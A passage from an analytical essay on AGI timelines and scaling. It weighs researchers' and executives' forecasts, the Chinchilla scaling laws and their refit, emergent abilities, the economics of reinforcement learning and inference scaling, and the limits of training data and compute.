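Hassabis disagrees with Brockman partly because he sets a higher bar for AGI. He requires a system to have every cognitive ability that people have, including the ability to devise a new theory of physics or found a new style of painting, as well as physical skill. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes his "Einstein Test", in which a system trained only on knowledge up to 1911 would have to work out general relativity for itself. A system could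 handle nearly all computer work and still fail this test. Hassabis and Brockman could therefore expect the same machine in 2028 and disagree about whether to call it AGI.

Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist before he co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), departs further from current practice. In November 2025 he told Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers". He said a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. He thinks reliable generalisation is missing, since models generalise far worse than people do.

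Sutskever wrote on X that scaling would keep producing improvements and progress would not stall, but that something important would still be missing. He posted this within days of his most quoted line, that present methods "will go some distance and then peter out", which sounds like a forecast of a plateau. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) describes the post as walking back his comments. It is closer to a clarification, because he had already told Patel that current methods would continue to improve without becoming the system he was looking for.

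Sutskever also objects to the term AGI. He argues that a human would not qualify by the usual standard, because people lack most of the knowledge it requires and learn each job by doing it. He compares the system he wants to build to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but could train as a programmer or a doctor.

### Language models are the wrong basis

LeCun told the news agency AFP in February 2025 that AI would not reach human level "by just scaling up LLMs" (Barfield, 2025, *Startups and academics clash*). Hassabis, speaking a year later, also doubted that scaling alone is enough, but they differ on what to build on. LeCun wants a different kind of system, which learns an abstract model of how the world works, largely from sights and sounds. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he disagreed with LeCun's view of large models as a dead end. He also considers world models essential, but he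 wants to combine them with Google's existing models.

Richard Sutton argues in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods using large amounts of computation tend to beat systems designed to imitate human thinking. Amodei cites the essay as the same idea as his own hypothesis. Sutton, however, has praised Marcus for making the case about "the limitations of LLMs", which R&D World presents as a public reversal. It may not be one, because someone can accept the essay's recommendation of general learning methods and still think language models are the wrong method to scale. Patel, who interviewed Sutton in 2025, tentatively paraphrases his objection: a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need special training environments to learn how to use a spreadsheet.

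Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks often perform poorly on material unlike what they were trained on. In 2022 he wrote that scaling was not a law of the universe and would not solve the core problems. At the Royal Society in October 2025, he said that the mind has parts that work in different ways, so AI should combine specialised components too. His favourite example is AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that only predicts protein structures. Hassabis is closer to Marcus on combining methods than their public roles suggest. He also cites AlphaFold as a model for hybrid systems, and says such hybrids may be needed to discover new knowledge.

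Chollet's position is harder to determine from the quotation now circulating. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026), published by TechRadar on 3 October 2026, repeats his comment that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". He said this in 2024 on Patel's podcast, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so he was not assessing the models of 2026. He was complaining that the industry had concentrated too heavily on language models, which concerned how long AGI would take rather than whether it was possible.

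Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known figures in the field, often come up in these debates because they warn that powerful AI could be dangerous. Barfield cites them as exceptions to academic scepticism. But someone can warn about powerful AI without predicting which method will produce it, and could share their concerns while agreeing with LeCun about language models.

### Who has changed position

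Amodei's view of scaling has changed least. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, also finds it broadly the same as in 2017. In 2023 he predicted that within about three years a model would be hard to tell apart from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel told him in 2026 that he had been right, but that the result was unsatisfying, because Patel had expected such a system to automate large parts of office work. The forecast was accurate about conversation, but conversational ability turned out to be a weaker sign of economic usefulness than Patel had assumed.

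His dates have moved slightly. According to The Free Press Journal, he said at Davos in January 2025 that AI would take two to three years to outdo nearly everyone at nearly everything, which means by early 2028. In February 2026 he gave a hunch of one to three years, which runs to early 2029. He described the goal differently each time, so this may not be a real delay.

Hassabis's dates have moved much more, and not always in the same direction. In January 2025 he put AGI three to five years away, and *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* lists planning and long-term memory among the missing abilities. A year later he told Kantrowitz five to ten years. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that by May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030, or possibly sooner. That October he told The Wall Street Journal's magazine that he expected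 AGI within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer", according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

| When Hassabis spoke | His estimate | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Three to five years | 2028 to 2030 |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly sooner | About 2030 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

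His latest forecast therefore returns to roughly the dates he gave in January 2025. The change during 2026 was still large, and Tom's Guide attributes part of it to progress with agents, systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. His account of what is missing has changed far less. In April 2026 he still named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning. He seems more confident that researchers will fill these gaps soon, rather than convinced that the gaps don't matter. He has also acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take AGI seriously, which is a reason not to give much weight to a change of a year or two.

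Sutskever's change of view is the most significant, because he helped to establish the approach he now considers insufficient. His work on AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, showed early on what scale could do. In late 2024 he told Reuters that gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued, as the Centre for Future Generations' *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* recounts. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall* quotes him as still talking about scaling at that point: "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever." A year later he said that nobody yet knew how to build the right thing, citing the finite supply of training data and the fact that models still generalise poorly.

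### Marcus's list of lost believers

In March 2026 Marcus said that insiders were losing faith in scaling. His *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* names eight people. Some of them support his case, but the list as a whole is weaker evidence than it appears.

Marcus's main evidence is Altman's remark that another architecture probably remains to be discovered. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* gives a fuller version, in which Altman bets that it would be "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs". LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) are an older design that transformers largely replaced in language processing. The remark shows that Altman thinks the transformer can be surpassed, but not that he thinks AGI requires a replacement. He apparently made it while answering a question about undervalued areas of research, in the same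 February talk in which he promised the sophomores AGI by graduation. He also suggested using AI to help find the new architecture. In the remarks reported three months after Marcus's post, he defended scaling as firmly as ever.

Altman does expect more than larger training runs, though. In December 2025 he predicted that the next big breakthrough would come when AI gained "infinite, perfect memory", according to The Independent's *OpenAI boss Sam Altman predicts next big AI breakthrough* (2025). That is fairly similar to what Hassabis lists among the missing abilities. Whether the two men agree depends on whether better memory counts as a new idea.

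Marcus is right that Hassabis doubts scaling alone will be enough, but wrong to present this as a recent loss of faith, since Hassabis was already listing missing abilities in January 2025. Sutskever did change his mind about whether scaling is enough, though he still expects gains from it. LeCun has spent decades promoting other approaches, so he had little faith in scaling to begin with.

The evidence for the other four is weak. Marcus cites an admission that Elon Musk's company xAI was "not built right" and a delay to the latest model from Mark Zuckerberg's Meta, but neither shows that Musk or Zuckerberg doubts scaling. Marcus says that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google have hinted at scepticism, but he quotes neither of them. Of the six, only Hassabis and Sutskever clearly say that something beyond scaling is probably or certainly needed. Their agreement is worth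 taking seriously because both built leading systems.

### What the speakers stand to gain

Company heads need investors to believe that large spending will pay off. The Stanford Daily cited a September 2025 Reuters report that OpenAI expected to burn about $115 billion through 2029. Altman answered such concerns by saying that investors will readily fund a company that can turn a billion dollars into three. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told AFP that the companies had made big investments which "have to pay off". Hassabis raised a similar doubt about his competitors when he asked why a company that expected AGI soon would sell advertisements. He is a competitor too, and Google earns money from this technology whether or not it is called AGI.

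Anthropic's spending decisions are hard to interpret, although such decisions can be a better guide to belief than interviews. Amodei told Patel that the company's annual revenue had grown tenfold each year, to about $10 billion, and that two more such years would bring it to $1 trillion. He said that if he bought computing power on that assumption and revenue reached only $800 billion, the company would go bankrupt, so he buys much less. This could suggest that he believes his forecast less than he says, but he explains that he is fairly sure when the technology will arrive and much less sure how quickly customers will pay for it. The commentary on his interview describes the same gap between words and actions, and acknowledges that a company growing so fast has reason to be careful.

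The critics have interests as well. Sutskever's company has raised $3 billion to pursue a different approach, and its case to investors is stronger if current methods fall short. He will not describe his ideas publicly, so outsiders can't judge whether they would work. LeCun has launched a startup, AMI Labs, to build the kind of world model he has long recommended, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the AI publication Transformer. Marcus built an AI company and sold it to Uber, and his public reputation now rests heavily on his criticism of language models. Altman has complained that some sceptics tie their identity to a position and can't let it go. The same could happen to Altman, who says his company began with the "one idea" of scaling.

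Someone with a stake in a view may still be sincere, because the belief may have come first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI's future at Cambridge, told AFP that people optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies developing them. Similarly, LeCun held his views long before he had a startup to promote.

The most informative statements are those that go against the speaker's interests. Altman admitted that language models are much worse than people at long tasks requiring judgement, and Amodei told Patel that he did not believe "we're basically at AGI". LeCun rejected the idea that scaling language models would lead to human-level AI while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was spending heavily on them. Sutskever, whose company depends on finding something better than scaling, made a point of saying that scaling would keep producing improvements.

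## What extra computing power buys

Developers use scaling laws, formulas fitted to the results of many smaller training runs, to help choose how large a model to train. A scaling law predicts a model's error from its size, amount of data or compute. These formulas are the main quantitative reason to expect more compute to keep improving language models. They also imply that each further improvement takes far more compute than the last, so sceptics cite them as well as optimists.

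### From Kaplan to Hoffmann

A language model's loss measures its prediction error. The loss on each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 10% gives 2.30. Researchers average this loss over a large body of text.

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss followed a power law: each doubling of an input, such as parameters or tokens, cut the loss by a fixed percentage, as long as the other inputs weren't a bottleneck. For parameters, the cut was about 5%. The depth and width of the network made little difference by comparison. Amodei, who had written down his own scaling hypothesis three years earlier, was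 a co-author.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional compute between model size and training data, and recommended using most of it to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, they advised making the model 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times the data. Developers broadly followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

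Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that such models had been trained on far too little data for their size. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights and normally falls towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run. A model partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one that has completed a shorter schedule on the same amount of data. Kaplan and colleagues therefore underestimated what shorter runs could achieve, which distorted their estimate of the best balance between size and data.

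Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. They summarised their results in a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from using a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it on finite data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

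Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. For each token, the model uses roughly two operations per parameter to process it and another four to work out how to adjust the weights. For a compute budget C, loss is lowest when N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both powers are one half, so a hundred times the compute should go into a model ten times larger, trained on ten times the data. Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model about 30 times larger and used only three times the data.

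### A hundred times the compute

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Multiplying both numbers by ten divides the size penalty by 10^0.34, which is 2.19, and the data penalty by 10^0.28, which is 1.91. The loss falls to 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81.

So a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 6%. The geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct token rises from 14.4% to 16.3%, and no model could raise it above 18.5%. The avoidable part of the loss, the part above E, falls by about half, from 0.25 to 0.12. The gain looks trivial as a share of the total loss but large as a share of the avoidable loss, and the formula doesn't establish which is the better guide to useful ability.

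The published constants were also wrong. They implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on only 20 and their other two methods supported that ratio. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI pointed out this mismatch, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a chart, and fitted the formula again. One of the original lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding the constants had made the fit even worse. The new values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, which give an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter.

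| Parameters | Training tokens | Relative compute | Loss, published constants | Loss, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

With the refitted constants, the first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.09 instead of 0.12. The room for improvement beyond Chinchilla shrinks by about a third, from 0.25 to 0.16. Besiroglu and colleagues restored support for the practical advice about data but lowered the estimate of what scaling can still achieve on this measure.

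Developers no longer follow the 20-to-1 rule closely. It gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards, which is lower for a smaller model. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 tokens per parameter according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

### Whether the curve continues

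These formulas support a forecast of continued progress only if they hold for training runs much larger than those used to fit them, lower loss brings new capabilities, and those capabilities remain worth their cost.

The larger run in the example would use about 5.9 × 10^25 operations. The largest of the nine fixed budgets that Hoffmann and colleagues studied was 3 × 10^21, about 20,000 times smaller. Chinchilla is evidence that some extrapolation works, since it had over four times as many parameters as the largest models they had used for the fit. But it mainly tested their advice on how to divide a budget between model size and training data, which has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the key results hold even when the inputs change considerably.

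The exact loss is harder to extrapolate. Kaplan and colleagues' law for compute has an exponent of 0.050 and no minimum loss, so a hundredfold increase in compute should cut the total loss by about 20%. That would lower Chinchilla's loss from 1.94 to 1.54, which is below the level that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula treats as perfect prediction. The two groups used different text and split it into tokens differently, so the comparison is only rough, but it shows how much two formulas that fit their data well can disagree outside the range of that data. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their trend had to flatten eventually, since loss can't fall below zero. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw a slight curve in their results and left it out of their formula.

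*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested this weakness. Hoffmann's formula describes the original runs well when fitted to all of them, but it does worse when fitted only to the smaller runs and used to predict the larger ones, and the error grows as the gap in compute widens. No accepted theory predicts where the curve should bend, either. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls it an open question why loss follows a power law at all.

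Some apparent failures of scaling laws can be the result of poorly tuned models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. They varied the training settings, such as the learning rate, and kept the best result at each size. When they tried only 4 combinations per size, no law was visible. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models were much more sensitive to these settings than large ones. Lourie and colleagues still warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss.

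This evidence makes it reasonable to expect loss to keep falling as compute grows, provided there is enough new text. It is much less reasonable to trust a forecast to the second decimal place, but the extrapolation errors do not show that gains are about to stop.

### From lower loss to new abilities

A lower loss is valuable only if it makes models more capable. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about GPT-3, Gwern argued that networks show new abilities as they absorb more data and compute. The reasoning is that a model can predict the next line of a proof or a legal argument well only if it captures something of how people produce them. But Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the original scaling laws describe accuracy on text from the same source as the training text, whereas AI research has always aimed to produce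 intelligent behaviour.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, 2024) distinguish two versions of the scaling hypothesis that people often confuse. The weak version is that error falls as a power law of compute, and an experiment could refute that claim. The strong version is that new cognitive abilities will unexpectedly appear as error falls. They consider the strong version unfalsifiable because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. An AGI forecast based on scaling depends on something close to the strong version.

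Researchers disagree about whether the "emergent abilities" of larger language models appear suddenly or gradually. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeeded. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric can create the jump. For example, if a test gives credit for a ten-step problem only when every step is right, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time, independently, will solve 3% of the problems. At 90% per step it will solve 35%, and at 99% it will solve 90%. The model's skill at each step improves steadily, but its test score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

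This explanation accounts for only some of the jumps. Lourie and colleagues reviewed the later research and concluded that better metrics reduce the irregularity but don't remove it. Larger models do worse on some tasks, and on others performance falls and then recovers as models grow. In earlier work, they found that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

Even where Schaeffer's explanation is right, it helps forecasters only to a limited extent. An employer who needs all ten steps done correctly will still see a sudden change from useless to useful. To predict that change, a forecaster would have to measure the single-step skill in advance, and nobody knows what the steps are for an ability such as running a research project. If the jumps are real, forecasting is even harder, because an ability absent from today's models might appear with the next increase in scale, or never.

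Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), whose work Lourie and colleagues use, report a more encouraging result for the second premise. They found that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities when they have the same loss, even if their size, architecture and training settings differ. This is a strong link between loss and ability, but it only connects models with the same loss and doesn't show which abilities would appear at a loss no model has reached. The same-data condition is also a serious restriction, because developers keep changing their data.

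### Small models that beat larger ones

Sara Hooker's essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast. Hooker used to head Cohere Labs and was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, according to MBI Deep Dives' *Scaling Law Skepticism*. In a 2024 essay on laws that regulate models by the compute used to train them, she had already asked whether bigger is always better.

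Her main evidence is that newer small models outperform older large ones. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beats Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23 with 8 billion beats BLOOM with 176 billion. According to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026), she found the same trend across two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models. She also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training loss, not performance on real tasks.

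The leaderboard comparison is about parameters, which are only one part of scale. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so training it took about 20% more compute than training Chinchilla, a model almost nine times its size. Part of what Hooker describes is therefore a shift from adding parameters to adding data, which is still scaling. That shift can't explain everything, because Falcon 180B used more compute than Llama 3 8B and still scored lower. Better data and better methods must account for the rest.

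Those improvements have been rapid. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 22 months. At the eight-month rate, a model can match one from two years earlier with an eighth of the compute. This trend would produce examples like Hooker's, but it is also compatible with continued returns to scale, because a developer could use the newer methods in a large model too.

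To show that the returns have fallen, Hooker would need to compare large and small models built with the same methods and data, and find that the gap between them had narrowed. Comparing an old large model with a new small one mixes the effect of scale with that of two years of research. Hooker has a stronger case for her narrower point that anyone who predicts a model's abilities from its compute alone will often be wrong, because method and data matter so much.

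### What the gains cost

Even if more compute keeps bringing new abilities, developers will stop buying it when those abilities are no longer worth the price. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, has made this argument in the most detail. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute, and called this "a pretty bad scaling relationship".

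Ord's figure comes from Kaplan's compute exponent, which implies that halving the whole loss takes 2^(1/0.050), or 2^20 (about a million), times as much compute. In Hoffmann's formula, a hundredfold increase in compute halves the avoidable part of the loss, but no amount could halve the total. Ord's figure therefore makes progress look harder than the worked example does, though both show steady gains from exponentially growing inputs.

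Whether this is a bad bargain depends on how a model's value grows with its ability, which loss doesn't measure. A reader who questioned Ord in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* made this point using the length of the tasks that models can complete. If a person's time has a constant price, a task twice as long is worth only twice as much, which isn't enough to pay for ten times the compute. But a model that can do a month's work unaided might replace an employee, while one that stops after a day still needs a manager to check and combine its results. This connects the second premise to the third, because a sudden jump in usefulness could justify a cost that a smooth improvement wouldn't.

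### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

By late 2024, many people in the industry thought the gains from pre-training were running out. No company had produced a convincing leap in the nearly two years since GPT-4. But Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl argued in AI as Normal Technology's *Is AI progress slowing down?* that it was too early to declare model scaling dead. They also said industry leaders' sudden change of mind was a reason not to trust those leaders' forecasts in either direction.

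GPT-4.5 then seemed to confirm the suspicion. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as its largest model so far, and Ord puts its pre-training compute at about ten times the earlier level. It wrote more naturally and had broader knowledge, but it did much worse at competition mathematics than o3-mini, a small model trained to reason at length. It was also very expensive to use, and OpenAI removed it from its developer API within months.

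GPT-4.5's modest improvement was weaker evidence of a plateau than it seemed. According to Ord, each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about a hundred times more pre-training compute, so a tenfold increase is only half a step on a logarithmic scale. Hoffmann's formula predicts that using ten times Chinchilla's compute would reduce loss from 1.94 to 1.86, a modest improvement consistent with what users saw. Comparing GPT-4.5 with a reasoning model also meant comparing two different kinds of training. The episode did show that OpenAI could get more for its money elsewhere.

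GPT-5, released that August, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has published neither figure, so this estimate relies on indirect evidence. In early 2026, Ord thought that RL compute could still grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and then tenfold again, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.5 at that scale. This implies that OpenAI had gone back to pre-training runs about a tenth the size of GPT-4.5's. If GPT-5 started from one of those runs, it would have used only about a fifth of GPT-4.5's compute, even if RL doubled its total.

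OpenAI had good commercial reasons to do this. A smaller model costs less per token, so it is cheaper to serve to hundreds of millions of people and can reason for longer on the same budget. RL was also very cheap at first. If RL adds 1% to the cost of pre-training, using ten times as much RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pre-training cost, an increase of about 9%, whereas using ten times as much pre-training raises the pre-training cost tenfold.

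### How reinforcement learning and inference scale

When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it published two charts of the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students. One plotted the score against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used to answer. On both charts, the score rose by roughly the same amount each time the compute was multiplied by a given factor.

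In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared the slopes. A hundred times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since the second slope is about half as steep, he estimates that RL compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute. OpenAI's chart for o3, the next model, fits this estimate fairly well, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. These readings are rough, however, and a gain of exactly 33 points per hundredfold increase would put the required growth nearer 4,000-fold than 10,000-fold.

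RL is inefficient because it gives the model so little information. In pre-training, the model gets feedback on every token it predicts, whereas in RL it may write thousands of tokens of reasoning and then receive a single mark for the final answer. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training.

Ord also thinks that most of the benefit of RL comes from teaching models to use longer reasoning. His *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* argues this at length and illustrates it by comparing two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. When their answers were the same length, the reasoning version was only slightly better than the model it probably came from. It gained much more by reasoning for about 30 times as long. The training cost was small, but the longer answers add to the cost of every use.

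But RL and inference are not interchangeable, because a model without RL would mostly ramble if it ran a hundred times longer. Ord's exchange rate applies to models that have already learned to reason, and it provides little evidence of how much the first stage of that learning helped.

### Ord's forecast and Epoch AI's reply

Ord concludes that the period when companies could scale up RL cheaply is ending. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI showed a chart suggesting it had spent as much compute on RL as on pre-training. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase in RL makes the whole training run 5.5 times more expensive, and each later tenfold increase makes it nearly ten times more expensive. Ord estimates that by November 2025 companies had already increased RL a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. A second millionfold increase would cost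 about a million times as much.

To compare this with earlier progress, Ord uses older research suggesting that a hundredfold increase in pre-training, about the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, improves a model roughly as much as a thousandfold increase in inference. If RL takes twice as many powers of ten as inference, the same gain would take a millionfold increase in RL. For Grok 4, this would mean replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five new data centres, then using five years of the world's electricity. Ord allowed for "another jump or two" from RL. After that, he thinks only longer reasoning will be left as a way to scale compute, and it multiplies the cost of every use. In the discussion thread, he expected a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

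In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* accepted much of this, agreeing that extra inference often gives a better return than extra RL on tasks a model can already solve, and that harder tasks cost more to run. But it objected that the cost of any particular ability falls quickly and that the evidence on RL is thin.

The cost of reaching a given score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, has fallen quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The newer model costs more per token, so the total cost fell by about a factor of three in eight months, or about fivefold over a year. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall very roughly five to ten times a year. If the fastest rate continued, a task that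 costs $50,000 when a model first manages it could cost $500 two years later. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also found that the price of a given benchmark score fell rapidly, but they stressed that much of the progress in top scores had depended on more expensive models.

Epoch AI acknowledged that smaller models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle and do unusually well on benchmarks, so costs may be falling more slowly than benchmark results suggest. The evidence also doesn't fully address Ord's claim, which was mainly about the cost of improving the best models. A falling price for last year's ability mostly helps people who are satisfied with that ability. Epoch AI later wrote in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that access to the best models may become more expensive while ordinary users move to smaller ones.

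Still, some of the savings carry over to the best models. Faster chips and more concise reasoning let a company run more inference for the same money. A tenfold saving would add about 30 percentage points on Ord's o1 chart, half of what he attributes to a hundredfold increase in inference. Progress could continue at a constant cost, but it would come largely from better engineering rather than from scaling in the strict sense. This is compatible with optimism about AI, but it weakens the claim that added compute is enough.

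The objection about RL is the stronger of the two. OpenAI removed the compute figures from its original o1 charts, and Ord read the slopes off a few points, all from models released by 2025. Epoch AI cites experiments in which one RL method improved more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in compute as another. If the leading companies had doubled their slope in the same way, RL's disadvantage relative to inference would disappear. But the experiments were much smaller than o1's training, so they show only that the slope can change a lot. A steeper slope also wouldn't bring back the old prices, because once RL makes up half the cost of training, a large increase is expensive however well it works.

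In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord extends his argument to agents and suggests that the cost of completing longer tasks may be growing faster than the length of the tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* responds that compute use may be rising for two reasons at once. Models may use more compute on the same task, which can't continue forever, and they may use more because the tasks are bigger, just as a person charges more for a month's work than for a day's. If the cost stays below a person's wages for the same job, a rising bill indicates wider use rather than a limit.

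The supply of inference is also growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, it would grow a hundredfold in about three years. That would be enough for one of Ord's 20%-to-80% improvements if the number of users stayed the same, but the number of users will change.

### Whether pre-training has reached a plateau

Models trained with more RL and allowed to reason for longer solved problems that their predecessors could not, so the disappointments of 2024 did not mark the end of all gains from compute. These results do not show that pre-training still works as well as it used to, or that it has stopped working.

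Ord's evidence that pre-training scaling has stalled is mostly that companies stopped increasing pre-training compute at the old pace. A slowdown in inputs is weak evidence of a plateau in results. GPT-5 isn't evidence of a plateau if its pre-training run was smaller than the previous one, and GPT-4.5 was a single step of modest size whose result was close to what the formula would suggest. RL was so much cheaper to expand that companies would have chosen it even if pre-training were working exactly as Hoffmann and colleagues described.

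The sceptics have a better argument about which abilities the new compute improves. Pre-training improves a model on everything people write about, while RL works best where a program can check the answer. Ord observes in the discussion thread that progress on benchmarks has therefore become a poorer guide to how good models are at everything else. If broad improvement came mainly from pre-training, slower growth in pre-training could hold models back in ways that mathematics and programming scores would not show.

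The price advantage that drew developers away from pre-training also disappears as RL takes up more of the budget, so they will have a reason to try much larger pre-training runs again. If the loss in those runs no longer fell as predicted, pre-training would have reached a plateau. If the loss did fall as predicted but the models gained no new abilities, the problem would lie in the link between loss and capability, and Hooker's doubts would be much harder to dismiss.

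## Whether data, chips, power and money can keep growing

Progress could slow even if every scaling law holds, because developers might run short of text, chips, electricity or money. For a few years, users might not notice the difference between such a shortage and a plateau, but more money or a new power station can end only the shortage.

Since 2020, developers have increased the compute used to train leading language models about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. By comparison, mobile phone adoption doubled each year in the 1980s, when it was growing fastest. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Most of the growth in compute has come from higher spending. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.49 times as much computing as it did a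 year earlier, which together give roughly the fivefold increase.

Some of the extra money has paid for longer training runs. Their length has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI expects it to reach an economic limit of about nine months by around 2027. Rather than train for longer than that, a developer would do better to wait and start with newer chips and methods. Once runs stop getting longer, developers would have to add hardware faster than they do now to keep compute growing fivefold a year.

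### How much text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated when developers would use up the supply of public text written by people. They started with the amount of text on the indexed web, subtracted low-quality pages, and then raised the figure because a model can learn from good text more than once. This gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens. If training sets kept growing on trend, developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if they trained small models on unusually large amounts of text.

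A rough calculation from later figures gives a date in the same range. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2.7 × 10^28 operations, or 54 times Grok 4's total. If training compute grows fivefold a year from July 2025, developers would reach that total in early 2028.

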